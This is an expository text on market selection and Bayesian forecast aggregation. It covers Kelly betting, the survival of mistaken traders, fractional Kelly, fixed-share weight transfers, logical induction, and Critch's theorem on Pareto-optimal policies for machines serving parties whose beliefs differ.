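Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. An accurate trader has γ = 5, and an equally patient rival believes the chance is 0.6 and has γ = 1. The rival's error puts it at a disadvantage of 0.0216 nats a period, while economic growth at rate g per period puts the accurate trader at a disadvantage of 4g. If the economy grows by more than about 0.54% a period, the mistaken trader ends up with nearly all the wealth. In a shrinking economy, a higher γ is an advantage.

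Blume and Easley point out that growth would have the same effect without uncertainty, so "risk aversion" is a misleading name for what γ does here. A trader with a high γ wants steady consumption over time. In a growing economy, such a trader spends more early on in anticipation of a richer future, which leaves less wealth for later.

If everyone has the same constant γ, the growth term is the same for all and accuracy decides again. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, ask whether a mistaken trader can survive when traders differ in nothing but their beliefs. They find that it is possible if γ rises with consumption. The reason is that the first-order condition fixes the ratio of marginal utilities, which need not resemble the ratio of consumption. Suppose that, above some low level, marginal utility is e^(−c). For equally patient traders, the condition then reads

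c₁ − c₂ = ln[p₁(h)/p₂(h)] + a constant.

The evidence now determines the difference between the traders' consumption instead of the ratio. An accurate trader gains about 22 units over 1,000 rounds against a rival who believes a probability is 0.6 when it is 0.7. If total consumption starts at 1 and grows by 2% a round, it reaches about 400 million by round 1,000, and each trader consumes almost exactly half. If the total grew by only 0.01 units a round, the accurate trader would consume nearly all of it.

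In general, the mistaken trader survives if relative risk aversion, γ, grows faster than the evidence against the trader, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The trader vanishes if either γ or total consumption is bounded. Economists' most common assumption, a constant γ shared by everyone, is the borderline case between these outcomes. Kogan and colleagues give a family of utility functions in which a trader with a constant bias survives even if γ rises only slowly with consumption.

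Kogan and colleagues prove that when γ rises without bound, traders with identical beliefs converge to equal shares of consumption, however unequal their initial wealth was. In the equation above, for example, two such traders consume amounts that differ by a constant, which becomes negligible as the economy grows. Few people would expect this of a real economy. Rising γ is therefore a weak explanation for why mistaken investors persist, though it does show how far the survival theorem extends.

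### Influence without wealth

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) show in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that a trader who has lost nearly everything can still affect prices. In their model, two traders with logarithmic utility each own half of a stock that pays a single dividend at the end. In one illustration, the dividend is paid after 400 periods, and its expected value grows by 12% a period. One trader knows this, while the other thinks it shrinks by about 1% a period.

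On the most likely path, the pessimist owns about six trillionths of the wealth after 100 periods. Yet the stock's price is still about five times as volatile as it would be without the pessimist. This influence lasts for about the first third of the horizon, however long it is.

The pessimist affects the stock's price by betting on disasters. In an outcome where the final dividend is tiny, an extra unit of consumption is extremely valuable, and buying a few units is enough to change its price. With logarithmic utility, each dollar spent on claims to consumption in an outcome raises their price by an amount proportional to 1/C, where C is total consumption in that outcome. Disasters are very unlikely, but consumption in them is worth so much that they affect the stock's price today.

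Moderate optimists have an advantage in the same model. Nobody consumes until the end, so an accurate trader cannot make up for cautious investing by saving more. With γ = 2, the accurate trader takes too little risk to maximize growth, and optimism corrects for this. An optimist who overestimates the dividend's growth by up to about 6.5 percentage points ends up with nearly all the wealth if the horizon is long enough.

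In their 2009 paper, Kogan and colleagues let traders consume throughout and set a stricter test for influence, based on how the prices of Arrow securities change over a fixed interval. If γ is bounded, a trader who vanishes also loses influence by this test. In some economies with unbounded γ, the influence persists because it depends on how much the trader's share of consumption fluctuates, not on how large that share is. They also note that some long-lived assets may stay mispriced even when a trader has no influence by the stricter test.

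*Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) considers a stubborn trader whose forecast errors change over time. Total disagreement can drive this trader's consumption share to zero, but the trader's effect on the value of distant bonds depends on net disagreement, because optimistic and pessimistic errors can offset each other.

A simple mixture can also give a predictor influence far beyond its weight. Suppose a predictor with one millionth of the weight gives an event a probability of 0.5, while all the others give it one in a billion. The mixture's probability is about 5 in 10 million, roughly 500 times the others' figure. A predictor with a tiny weight barely affects ordinary forecasts, but it can dominate the forecast for an event to which the leading predictors assign a probability even smaller than that weight.

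### Noise traders

Noise traders are people who trade on meaningless signals as if they were information. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, argued that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors. Nobody can predict their moods, so anyone who bets against them risks the price moving even further from the asset's true value. This risk deters rational investors, and noise traders earn more on average because they take on more risk.

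Higher expected returns do not guarantee survival, and the model could not test survival because it fixed the number of noise traders in advance. In a second paper, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues considered investors who misjudge how variable returns are. They concluded that these investors can come to own most of the wealth with a probability close to one, despite taking excessive risks, if they do not affect prices. Blume and Easley object to this condition because if mistaken traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and better-informed traders might be able to exploit that.

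De Long and colleagues also argued that noise traders could thrive as a group even if each one eventually fails, because a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to raise the group's share. Blume and Easley answer with a simple model in which each trader bets repeatedly on their own coin at even odds. Suppose every coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Informed Kelly bettors put 60% of their stake on heads, while noise traders, who believe the probability is 0.8, put 80% on heads. Everyone consumes the same fraction of their wealth, so consumption does not affect the comparison.

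| | Informed trader | Noise trader |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth factor per round | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Expected wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 1 | 50 | 83,500 |
| Wealth after 100 rounds with 60 heads | 7.5 | 0.0002 |

With infinitely many traders of each kind, average wealth would equal expected wealth in every round, and the noise traders as a group would come to hold nearly all the wealth. With any fixed number of traders, each noise trader's log wealth falls relative to an informed trader's by an average of 0.105 nats a round, and the group's share of wealth tends to zero in the long run. The two results differ only in whether the number of traders or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Blume and Easley consider the second result the relevant one, since no real market has infinitely many traders.

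The numbers support this argument. The noise traders' expected wealth of 83,500 comes mainly from those whose coins land heads about 86 times in 100, and only about one trader in 77 million gets that many. Starting with more noise traders helps very little, because such luck becomes exponentially rarer with each round. A thousand times as many could keep the group's wealth near its expected value for only about 44 more rounds. But the argument assumes that no new traders arrive. If newcomers keep replacing the noise traders who fail, as in the earlier model by De Long and colleagues, noise traders can continue to affect prices indefinitely.

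### The case for restricting bets

Blume, Cogley and colleagues challenge economists' usual view that trades that ruin mistaken investors are acceptable because everyone enters them willingly. In their example, a town votes on renovating a pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York. Half the voters support the plan because they expect it to bring crowds of tourists, and the other half because they expect the mall to be more pleasant without tourists. Everyone votes in favor, but half of them are bound to be disappointed. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Similarly, two people who disagree may both accept a bet because each expects to win, though one of them must lose.

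Blume and colleagues prove that if two traders in a complete market disagree about the probability of any history, the resulting division of consumption cannot be Pareto optimal under any single set of probabilities applied to both. With shared probabilities, optimality requires the ratio of their marginal utilities at a given date to be the same whatever has happened. When the traders disagree, this ratio depends on the probabilities each gave to the outcomes so far.

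The theorem does not show which division would be better, because that depends on the true probabilities. Suppose two traders have logarithmic utility, and the first gives an event a probability of 0.6 while the second gives it 0.4. In the market, the first consumes 60% of the total if the event happens and 40% if it doesn't. An equal split makes both better off only if the true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Otherwise the equal split hurts the trader whose belief was closer to the truth.

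A regulator is unlikely to know the true probabilities either, so Blume and colleagues judge each kind of market by its worst case. They let the true probability and both people's beliefs vary between 0.45 and 0.55, and record the welfare of whoever is worse off. The table gives the results for the two-person economy described earlier, with welfare expressed as the constant amount of consumption that would be equally good. With correct beliefs and equal chances of the high income, each person would get 0.5.

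| Type of market | Worst-case welfare | Gain over complete market |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.393 | – |
| Complete, with a transaction tax | 0.448 | 14% |
| Complete, with borrowing limited to two years' average income | 0.471 | 20% |
| Risk-free bond only | 0.480 | 22% |

Complete markets do badly because a mistaken person can lose almost everything. In the milder case, where the belief is 0.55 and the truth is 0.5, the losses are equivalent to a permanent cut in consumption of about 6%. The person losing wealth blames bad luck and expects to own everything eventually. The bond-only market limits these losses, but the pessimist who accumulates wealth there is still worse off than they would be with correct beliefs, because they put off too much consumption.

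Restricted markets do better under a worst-case test, because unrestricted betting allows the largest losses. The complete market does better than the bond-only one, though, if the truth is 0.5 and everyone's belief is between 0.49 and 0.51. A less extreme test averages the two people's welfare, using weights derived from the market. The bond-only market also does better under this test, by about 6% when the truth is 0.5. But for over half of the possible pairs of beliefs, switching between these two markets helps one person and hurts the other.

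Restrictions also have drawbacks. People need to borrow to insure themselves against low income, and a tight borrowing limit makes asset prices more volatile even as it steadies consumption. The best limit in the example is 36% of a year's average income, slightly more than the 33% that people with identical beliefs would borrow. Blume and colleagues regard the model's omission of any effect on incentives as its main limitation. A market that offers only a risk-free bond protects people from bad bets, but it has no price for either person's chance of a high income and so produces no forecast.

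### Unscored errors and unequal growth in a mixture

The one-asset market has a counterpart in a mixture, because under Bayes' rule an error lowers a predictor's weight only if it changes the probability the predictor gives to something observed. Suppose three horses have true winning chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, but the record shows only whether the third horse won. Predictor A gives the third horse 0.32 and divides the rest between the other two in the correct proportion. Predictor B gives the third horse 0.3 but swaps the chances of the other two.

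B gains 0.0009 nats on A per race, so it typically has a thousand times A's weight after about 7,400 races. If the record named every winner, A would typically have a thousand times B's weight after about 25 races. Recording more races does not help unless the record also shows which of the first two horses won. The same applies to forecasts about the results of actions nobody takes.

The other failures arise when something besides accuracy affects growth. Discount factors, saving rates and the growth term in the modified index each act as an extra factor on a predictor's weight every round, whatever the outcome. The cost of becoming accurate acts the same way. Blume and Easley cite a model by Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and the uninformed do not vanish. A Kelly bettor who believes a probability is 0.6 when it is really 0.7 outlasts a rival Kelly bettor who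 spends more than about 2.1% of their wealth each round to learn the correct value. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary theory in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In that paper, whether less rational traders persist depends on how the different types affect one another's returns and on differences in the frictions they face.

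A small advantage elsewhere can outweigh a small difference in accuracy. If a trader forecasts 0.68 when the true probability is 0.7, an extra 0.1% of wealth growth a round from another source makes up for the error.

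## Predictors that bet cautiously, abstain or are kept alive

Bayes' rule concentrates weight on one predictor even when several together would forecast better. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 and a true chance of 0.7, settling on 0.6 adds about 21,600 nats of log loss over a million rounds, compared with keeping an even blend. Concentration also slows the mixture's response when the source of the outcomes changes, because the new best predictor must first make up its rival's entire lead.

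Both problems come from the betting rule, so they can be addressed without changing the predictors' forecasts. Weight spreads differently if predictors bet less than the Kelly amount, sit out some rounds or receive small transfers from one another.

### Betting part of the Kelly stake

Many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, to reduce the swings in their wealth or to protect themselves against their own mistakes. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as full Kelly betting with a different belief. At price q, a bettor who believes p > q stakes the fraction

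λ(p − q)/(1 − q) = (p′ − q)/(1 − q), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q.

The bettor therefore acts like a full Kelly bettor whose belief has moved part of the way toward the price. The same holds when p is below q. A bettor with λ = 1 ignores the price as evidence, and one with λ near 0 almost accepts it as the truth. Bayesian reasoning can supply λ. If a bettor's belief rests on 20 observations, and the bettor thinks the price rests on 80 others, λ should be 20/100, or 0.2.

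A bettor who stakes half the Kelly amount places the same orders as a full Kelly bettor with half the wealth. The clearing price is therefore

q = Σ λᵢwᵢpᵢ / Σ λᵢwᵢ,

an average weighted by wealth times confidence. In the earlier market of three bettors, with forecasts of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and a price of 0.47, the price falls to 0.43 if the first bettor switches to half Kelly and the others do not.

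When the event happens, a cautious bettor's wealth changes by the factor 1 − λ + λp/q, where full Kelly gives p/q. If everyone uses the same λ, a little algebra shows how the price responds to an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

new q = q + k(y − q), with k = λV / [q(1 − q)].

Here V is the wealth-weighted variance of the bettors' beliefs. Under full Kelly, wealth concentrates on bettors whose beliefs are close to the observed frequency, so V shrinks and each outcome moves the price less than the one before. The price then behaves like an ordinary average of the outcomes. Smaller stakes keep wealth spread out, so V and k stay large and recent outcomes keep moving the price.

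Beygelzimer and colleagues saw this in a second simulation, again with 100 bettors and a true chance of 0.5, but with λ = 0.2. Over 150 rounds the price stayed much more volatile than the observed frequency and closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each outcome counts 0.96 times as much as the next, so it loses half its influence in 17 rounds. They tuned the 0.96 by hand. In the formula above, it corresponds to k = 0.04, which requires a variance of 0.05 when the price is near 0.5. After 69 successes in 150 rounds, full Kelly betting would have left a variance of only about 0.0016. The simulated wealth was spread much more evenly than that, though no Beta distribution fitted it.

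### When cautious bettors coexist

Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, explain why two cautious bettors can both survive. Suppose the true chance is 0.5, a pessimist believes 0.4, an optimist believes 0.7, and both use λ = 0.2 as the weight on their own belief. If the pessimist owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.4. The optimist then bets as though the chance were 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46, which is nearer the truth than the price, and so tends to gain. If the optimist owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.7, and the pessimist bets as though the chance were 0.64 and tends to gain for the same reason. Under full Kelly, the pessimist would end up with all the money because their belief is more accurate.

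Both bettors survive if the less accurate one gains when the more accurate one is rich. In this example the optimist gains if 0.4 + 0.3λ is below 0.6, so both survive for any λ under two thirds. Two bettors on the same side of the truth cannot coexist in this way, because the one nearer the truth stays nearer at every price between their beliefs.

Dindo and Massari prove that the price can then have a lower average relative entropy from the truth than any bettor's own belief. This requires the bettors to coexist and some blend of their beliefs to be more accurate than the best single belief. In a market of two, the more accurate bettor must also give the price some weight. If the pessimist above bet the full Kelly amount while the optimist stayed cautious, both would survive, but the price would on average be only as accurate as the pessimist's belief of 0.4. This is because a surviving bettor's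 average loss must match the market's, and a full Kelly bettor with a fixed belief has a fixed average loss.

They also prove that if some bettors' beliefs lie on both sides of the truth and those bettors rely almost entirely on the price, the price becomes almost exactly right. This can happen even though these bettors mostly follow the price, because each still gives a little weight to their own belief, and those small weights determine who gains whenever the price strays from the truth.

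Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014), in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, had found the same pattern by simulation. One bettor put the probability at 0.3 and the other at 0.8, while the true probability was 0.6. They ran each market for 100,000 rounds, averaged the last 10,000, and repeated this 1,000 times for each value of λ. With full Kelly, the bettor at 0.8 ended up with all the wealth. With λ = 0.01, that bettor held about 60% of the wealth on average and the other about 40%, which puts the average price close to 0.6. By the test above, both survive for any λ below about 0.85. Kets and colleagues count a bettor as surviving if expected wealth stays positive in the long run. Highly risk-averse bettors behaved almost identically to those with small λ, since they also make small bets.

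Smaller stakes make the price steadier but slower to approach the truth. In this market, with λ = 0.1, the price takes about 27 rounds to halve a small gap from the truth, and is later typically off by about 0.055. With λ = 0.001, halving the gap takes about 2,800 rounds, but the typical error is about 0.005.

Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, disputed the claim that the average price equals the truth. They repeated the experiment with a million runs per setting and found a small but persistent bias toward whichever bettor is more accurate. The formula for k explains this bias. When one bettor owns most of the money, V is small and the price moves in smaller steps, so it stays at those levels longer. In the example, it spends more time above 0.6 than below, which raises the average.

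The bias can be large when bettors are less cautious. With a true chance of 0.2, beliefs of 0.1 and 0.32, and λ = 0.96, Bottazzi and Giachini found an average price of 0.319, which is further from the true chance than the belief of 0.1 is. However, they prove that whenever both bettors survive, the average price is closer to the truth in relative entropy than either belief. They also confirm that the bias disappears as λ tends to zero, using an approximation that treats the price as moving continuously.

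They doubt that people would bet so little. A λ of 0.01 corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of roughly 75 to 120, whereas in a well-known experiment at most 6% of subjects had a coefficient above 1.37. Half and quarter Kelly, which they consider more realistic, leave a much larger bias. A designer who combines forecasts by computer, however, can choose any λ.

With more than two bettors, all of them survive if λ is very small. As λ rises, the less accurate bettors drop out until only the one with the closest belief on each side of the truth remains. If λ rises further, one of those two can also drop out.

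Bottazzi and Giachini also show that bettors must keep some belief of their own. They replace one of the two bettors with one who starts with a fixed belief and then adopts the last observed price as their belief. Each new price lies between the last one and the other bettor's belief, so the price always moves toward that belief, even if the imitator's initial belief was correct.

### Competing with the best blend

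The wealth rule for cautious bettors also works as a forecasting algorithm. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) analyses the same update,

new wᵢ = wᵢ(1 − λ + λpᵢ/q),

and bounds its regret against the best fixed blend of N predictors, chosen in hindsight. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes. With a suitable λ, the regret after T rounds is at most

2√(TN ln N) + ln N.

For the predictors at 0.6 and 0.8, the upper bound on the loss after a million rounds is about 2,360 nats, while the plain mixture loses 21,600. The best λ for that many rounds is about 0.0006. The bound is smaller than the plain mixture's expected loss only after about 12,000 rounds.

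The guarantee also weakens as the number of predictors rises. With 100 predictors, the bound after a million rounds is about 43,000 nats, whereas the plain mixture stays within 4.6 nats of the best single predictor. A sharper version of the bound depends mainly on how many predictors are ever the most accurate in a round. If all 100 make fixed forecasts of one yes-or-no event, only the predictors with the highest and lowest forecasts are ever the most accurate, and the bound falls to about 6,100 nats. Whether caution helps therefore depends on how much better a blend is than the best single predictor in it.

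The advantage of a blend comes from restoring it after every round. A cautious bettor in effect keeps 1 − λ of their wealth in reserve, bets the rest by the full Kelly rule, and then resets the split. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest a way to learn λ that is equivalent to never moving money between the reserve and the betting account. The betting account grows if the bettor forecasts better than the market and shrinks otherwise, so the fraction of wealth at stake rises and falls with the bettor's record. Someone who starts with half in each account can lose at most half their initial wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues recommend some caution of this kind because the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants in one online sports contest.

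A losing bettor survives in the cautious market by repeatedly drawing on the reserve. If everyone stopped resetting, the reserves would never enter the market. The money in the betting accounts would move by Bayes' rule again, and the price would settle on a single belief.

### Betting only on some rounds

A predictor may be good at one kind of question and useless at others. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997) give the example of sorting texts into categories, where some predictors naturally abstain on some texts. For instance, a predictor based on a single word gives no guidance on a document that lacks that word. The paper shows how to adapt algorithms that require a forecast from every predictor in every round so that predictors can abstain.

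In the market, a predictor abstains from a round by setting λ to 0 and bets by setting it to 1. The price is then the wealth-weighted average over those who bet. Their wealth is multiplied by the usual factor p/q, while everyone else's stays the same. The earlier proof carries over because a specialist's share changes only in the rounds it bets on and can never exceed 1. Over the rounds it bets on, the market's total log loss exceeds the specialist's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the specialist's starting share. For a specialist that starts with 1% of the wealth, the limit is 4.6 nats, however many rounds it abstains from.

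Abstention changes the outcome of the earlier example, in which a market is calm 95% of the time. Small errors in calm periods drove the trader who forecast crises perfectly out of the market. If that trader bets only in crises, it loses nothing in calm periods and gains 0.2 nats on its rival in each crisis period, so it eventually owns nearly all the wealth. Only the rival bets in calm periods, however, so its excellent forecasts still set the price then, however little money it has. When predictors can abstain, a predictor's share of total wealth therefore no longer measures its influence on a given forecast.

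Specialists must give a probability for each outcome whenever they bet. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, doesn't require this of its traders. The method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as a claim about a distant digit of π, before anyone has proved or refuted them. A share in each statement has a price and is worth $1 if the statement is true. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs that decide every day which shares to buy or sell, and their orders must vary continuously with the prices.

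A trader can ignore almost every statement. For example, it might buy only pairs of a statement and its negation, and only when a pair costs less than 95 cents. Exactly one of the two is true, so the pair pays out $1 and every such purchase makes a profit.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of truth and falsehood that agrees with the proofs found so far. A market is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast program exploits it. In such a market, the combined price of a statement and its negation must eventually stay near $1, because otherwise the trader above would keep earning.

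The construction lists all possible traders and gives each one a series of accounts, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm scales down any trade that could push an account's total loss past its budget. The account of trader number k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), so the weighted losses of all the accounts total at most $2. On day n, the algorithm finds prices at which the whole group can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices.

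Over all days, the group gains at most $1. The other accounts can lose at most $2 in total, so one account's weighted gains can't exceed $3, and its unweighted gains can't exceed $3 divided by its weight. This resembles the limit on a Kelly bettor, whose share can grow at most by the factor 1/w. But the weights halve at every step down the list, so a clever trader far down can earn an enormous amount before the prices reflect its information. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use.

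### Transfers that keep weights alive

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proposed a remedy for changing sources in the 1990s, which they called fixed share. After each Bayesian update, every predictor gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and the others divide it equally. If w̃ᵢ is the weight after the Bayesian update and there are N predictors, then

new wᵢ = (1 − α)w̃ᵢ + α(1 − w̃ᵢ)/(N − 1).

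In market terms, this is a wealth tax whose proceeds are immediately redistributed. No predictor's weight can fall much below α/(N − 1), so one that suddenly becomes the best has only a limited lead to overcome.

The regret bound comes from seeing fixed share as an ordinary Bayesian mixture over sequences of predictors. Imagine a hypothesis that follows predictor A for 10,000 rounds and then predictor B. Fixed share gives every such sequence a starting weight, as if after each round it stayed with the same predictor with probability 1 − α and otherwise moved to one of the others at random. For a sequence with m changes over T rounds, minus the logarithm of that weight is

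ln N + m ln[(N − 1)/α] + (T − 1 − m) ln[1/(1 − α)].

By the usual bound, this is the most that fixed share can lose relative to that sequence.

In the earlier case, the true chance is 0.7 for 10,000 rounds and then 0.6, with one predictor for each value. The plain mixture needs about 9,600 rounds to recover. With α = 0.0001, the newly correct predictor has at most about 9.2 nats to make up, which takes about 400 rounds.

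Under fixed share, however, the correct predictor gives up 0.01% of its weight each round even if the source never changes, so the mixture's regret against it grows by nearly 0.0001 nats a round indefinitely. A bettor who loses at any constant rate to a rival who knows the true probabilities will eventually hold almost none of their combined wealth.

Easley and colleagues avoid this by making the transfers shrink. After round t they add t^(−2) to each of the K weights and rescale:

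new wᵢ = (w̃ᵢ + t^(−2)) / (1 + K·t^(−2)).

They prove that if one of the predictors is correct throughout, regret against the best fixed forecast stays below a constant with high probability. If the source changes, but some predictor on the list is correct at each stage, regret against a forecaster who knew the changes in advance is of order n ln T, where n is the number of stages.

The rule works because t^(−2) has a finite sum over all rounds, about 1.64, but shrinks more slowly than a wrong predictor's weight, which declines exponentially. After 10,000 rounds, every predictor still has at least about one hundred-millionth of the weight. A predictor at that level must gain 18.4 nats on the others to recover, which takes about 800 rounds in the example.

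The table compares the three rules with a forecaster who always knew which of the two predictors was correct. The figure of 210 is an approximate expected loss, and the others are upper limits.

| Update rule | One change, halfway through 20,000 rounds | No change in 20,000 rounds | No change in a billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayes | 210 nats | 0.7 nats | 0.7 nats |
| Fixed share, α = 0.0001 | 11.9 nats | 2.7 nats | 100,000 nats |
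| Adding t^(−2) | 21.4 nats | 3.0 nats | 3.0 nats |

Fixed share does best when the designer can guess how often changes will come, as is possible here. Adding t^(−2) doesn't require that guess and increases the loss only slightly if no change ever comes.

### When the list may be wrong

Neither kind of transfer helps if the true model is not on the list. For this case, Easley and colleagues propose that a trader run a no-regret learner alongside the Bayesian. The trader uses the Bayesian's forecasts to bet, but also records what the learner would have earned. If the Bayesian falls too far behind the learner, the trader switches to the learner permanently.

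The threshold is hard to set because a Bayesian whose list contains the truth can also fall behind through bad luck. The threshold used here grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, T. If the list contains the truth, the probability of ever switching is at most 1/T, and expected regret against the best fixed forecast stays bounded. Whatever the outcomes, the trader's regret exceeds the learner's by at most the threshold plus a constant, so the trader's average regret per round still tends to zero.

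The threshold is very conservative in practice. The earlier Bayesian settles on 0.8 when the true chance is 0.7 and loses 0.028 nats a round. If the trader plans for a million rounds and has a good learner for comparison, the switch comes only after about 560,000 rounds, when the trader has lost nearly 16,000 nats.

For log loss, an ordinary mixture works better than switching. The trader can give half the money to the Bayesian and half to the learner, and let each bet its own share. By the regret bound, the trader's total log loss is then at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, above that of whichever does better. If the list contains the truth, regret remains bounded. If it doesn't, the trader does almost as well as the learner, and money shifts to the learner without the trader having to set a threshold for switching. Switching might still suit someone who can run only one strategy at a time.

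Weights can also stay alive by accident. Easley and colleagues' noisy Bayesian, described earlier, never settles on the true hypothesis, although the errors average zero. The update is

new log odds = (1 + η) × new evidence + (1 − η) × old log odds,

where η was 0.1 or −0.1 in the earlier case. On average the old log odds keep their full value, so the expected log odds grow exactly as they would for a perfect Bayesian. But that average depends on rare runs of errors that inflate the old evidence enormously. If the true chance is 0.7 and the other hypothesis is 0.6, the log odds usually stay around the level that a perfect Bayesian reaches after a few hundred rounds.

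Noise in the old log odds causes the harm, because each error in them multiplies everything learned so far. If the learner misjudged only the new evidence, by the same 10% in either direction, the errors would average out and the weight on the true hypothesis would still tend to 1.

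## Predictors with goals: weight as control over decisions

So far, a predictor's weight has determined only its influence on a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may take the chance of rain from a mixture, but the weights don't affect how much that person minds getting wet. Weight becomes control over decisions when the predictors are parties with their own goals and a single decision maker acts for all of them. A party that predicts accurately can then gain influence over what the group pursues as well as what it expects.

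*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who build a machine to act on their behalf. They might be a couple buying a household robot, or two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system rather than race to build their own. Each party has a utility function and its own beliefs about what the machine will observe and what its actions will achieve. Before the machine starts, they agree on a policy, a rule that gives the machine's action after every possible history of observations. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would raise one party's expected utility without lowering the other's, with each party's expected utility calculated from its own beliefs.

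When the parties have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the machine should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch proved that when their beliefs differ, the weights have to change according to Bayes' rule.

### Splitting a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the problem with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each.

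Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split.

A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. If it puts weight r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's, giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and splitting the cake scores 20. None of these scores depends on the colour.

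| Policy | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight on Alice below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed weight between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed weight above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Colour decides | Red to Alice, green to Bob | 27 | 27 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of the choices tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one of the parties would still never get more than half the cake.

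If the weights now start at 0.5 each and follow Bayes' rule, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, because she gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1. Giving her the cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. A green cake has the opposite effect, so the robot does what both of them wanted.

Small disagreements can eventually have the same result. Suppose the robot divides a cake every day after observing the weather. Alice gives rain a probability of 0.7, which is correct, and Bob gives it 0.6. Their weights start equal, and the logarithm of the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's grows by an average of 0.0216 nats a day, the same rate as in the wealth example with these two forecasts. At that rate, her weight passes 2/3 after about 32 days, although luck can easily delay this, and in the long run she gets practically every cake.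 Bob can still agree to the policy at the start, because he expects the log ratio to move in his favor by an average of 0.0226 nats a day.

### The theorem and its proof

Let h be the record of what the machine has observed so far, and let pᵢ(h) be the probability that party i gave to those observations, given the actions the machine took. Critch's theorem states that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after every record h, the machine chooses the action a that maximizes

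w₁ · p₁(h) · E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ · p₂(h) · E₂[U₂ | h, a].

Here E₁[U₁ | h, a] is the utility that party 1 expects, by its own beliefs, if the machine takes action a now and follows the policy afterward. The machine therefore uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob. It never needs to combine their beliefs into one forecast of what its actions will do.

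Critch begins the proof by assuming that the machine can choose at random between policies before it starts, which lets it achieve any average of their results. If each policy is plotted as a point showing the two parties' expected utilities, the possible points therefore form a convex region. Each Pareto-optimal point then maximizes some weighted sum w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], and w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights.

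Now imagine another coin, which nobody ever sees and which lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works as party 1 believes and the machine's task is to maximize party 1's utility. If it lands tails, the same goes for party 2. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary situation is exactly the weighted sum. A Pareto-optimal policy for two parties is therefore an optimal policy for one ordinary Bayesian who doesn't know how the coin landed. After the record h, that Bayesian gives heads the probability

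w₁p₁(h) / [w₁p₁(h) + w₂p₂(h)],

and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The denominator is the same for every action, so dropping it changes nothing and leaves the formula in the theorem.

The hidden coin corresponds to the choice of hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture, except that each hypothesis now comes with a goal. Critch points out that this ties facts to values in an odd way. People who made decisions like this might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world, when their observations had only changed the relative weights of goals they already had.

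If the parties share the same beliefs, p₁(h) and p₂(h) are always equal and cancel, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights. The weights also stay fixed if the parties disagree only about things the machine never observes. Such beliefs can still affect what the machine does, since it uses each party's beliefs to judge what is good for that party.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, later built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behaviour in a simple environment.

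### Weight is not wealth

The theorem has the same structure as the first-order condition behind market selection, in which aᵢβᵢᵗpᵢ(h)uᵢ′(cᵢ) is equal for all traders. If the machine's only decision after h is how to divide a fixed amount of one good, it maximizes the sum of wᵢpᵢ(h)uᵢ(cᵢ), which makes wᵢpᵢ(h)uᵢ′(cᵢ) equal for all parties. If the parties value later consumption less, each term is also multiplied by a discount factor. Trade in a complete market therefore leads to the kind of policy that Critch's parties would program into a machine.

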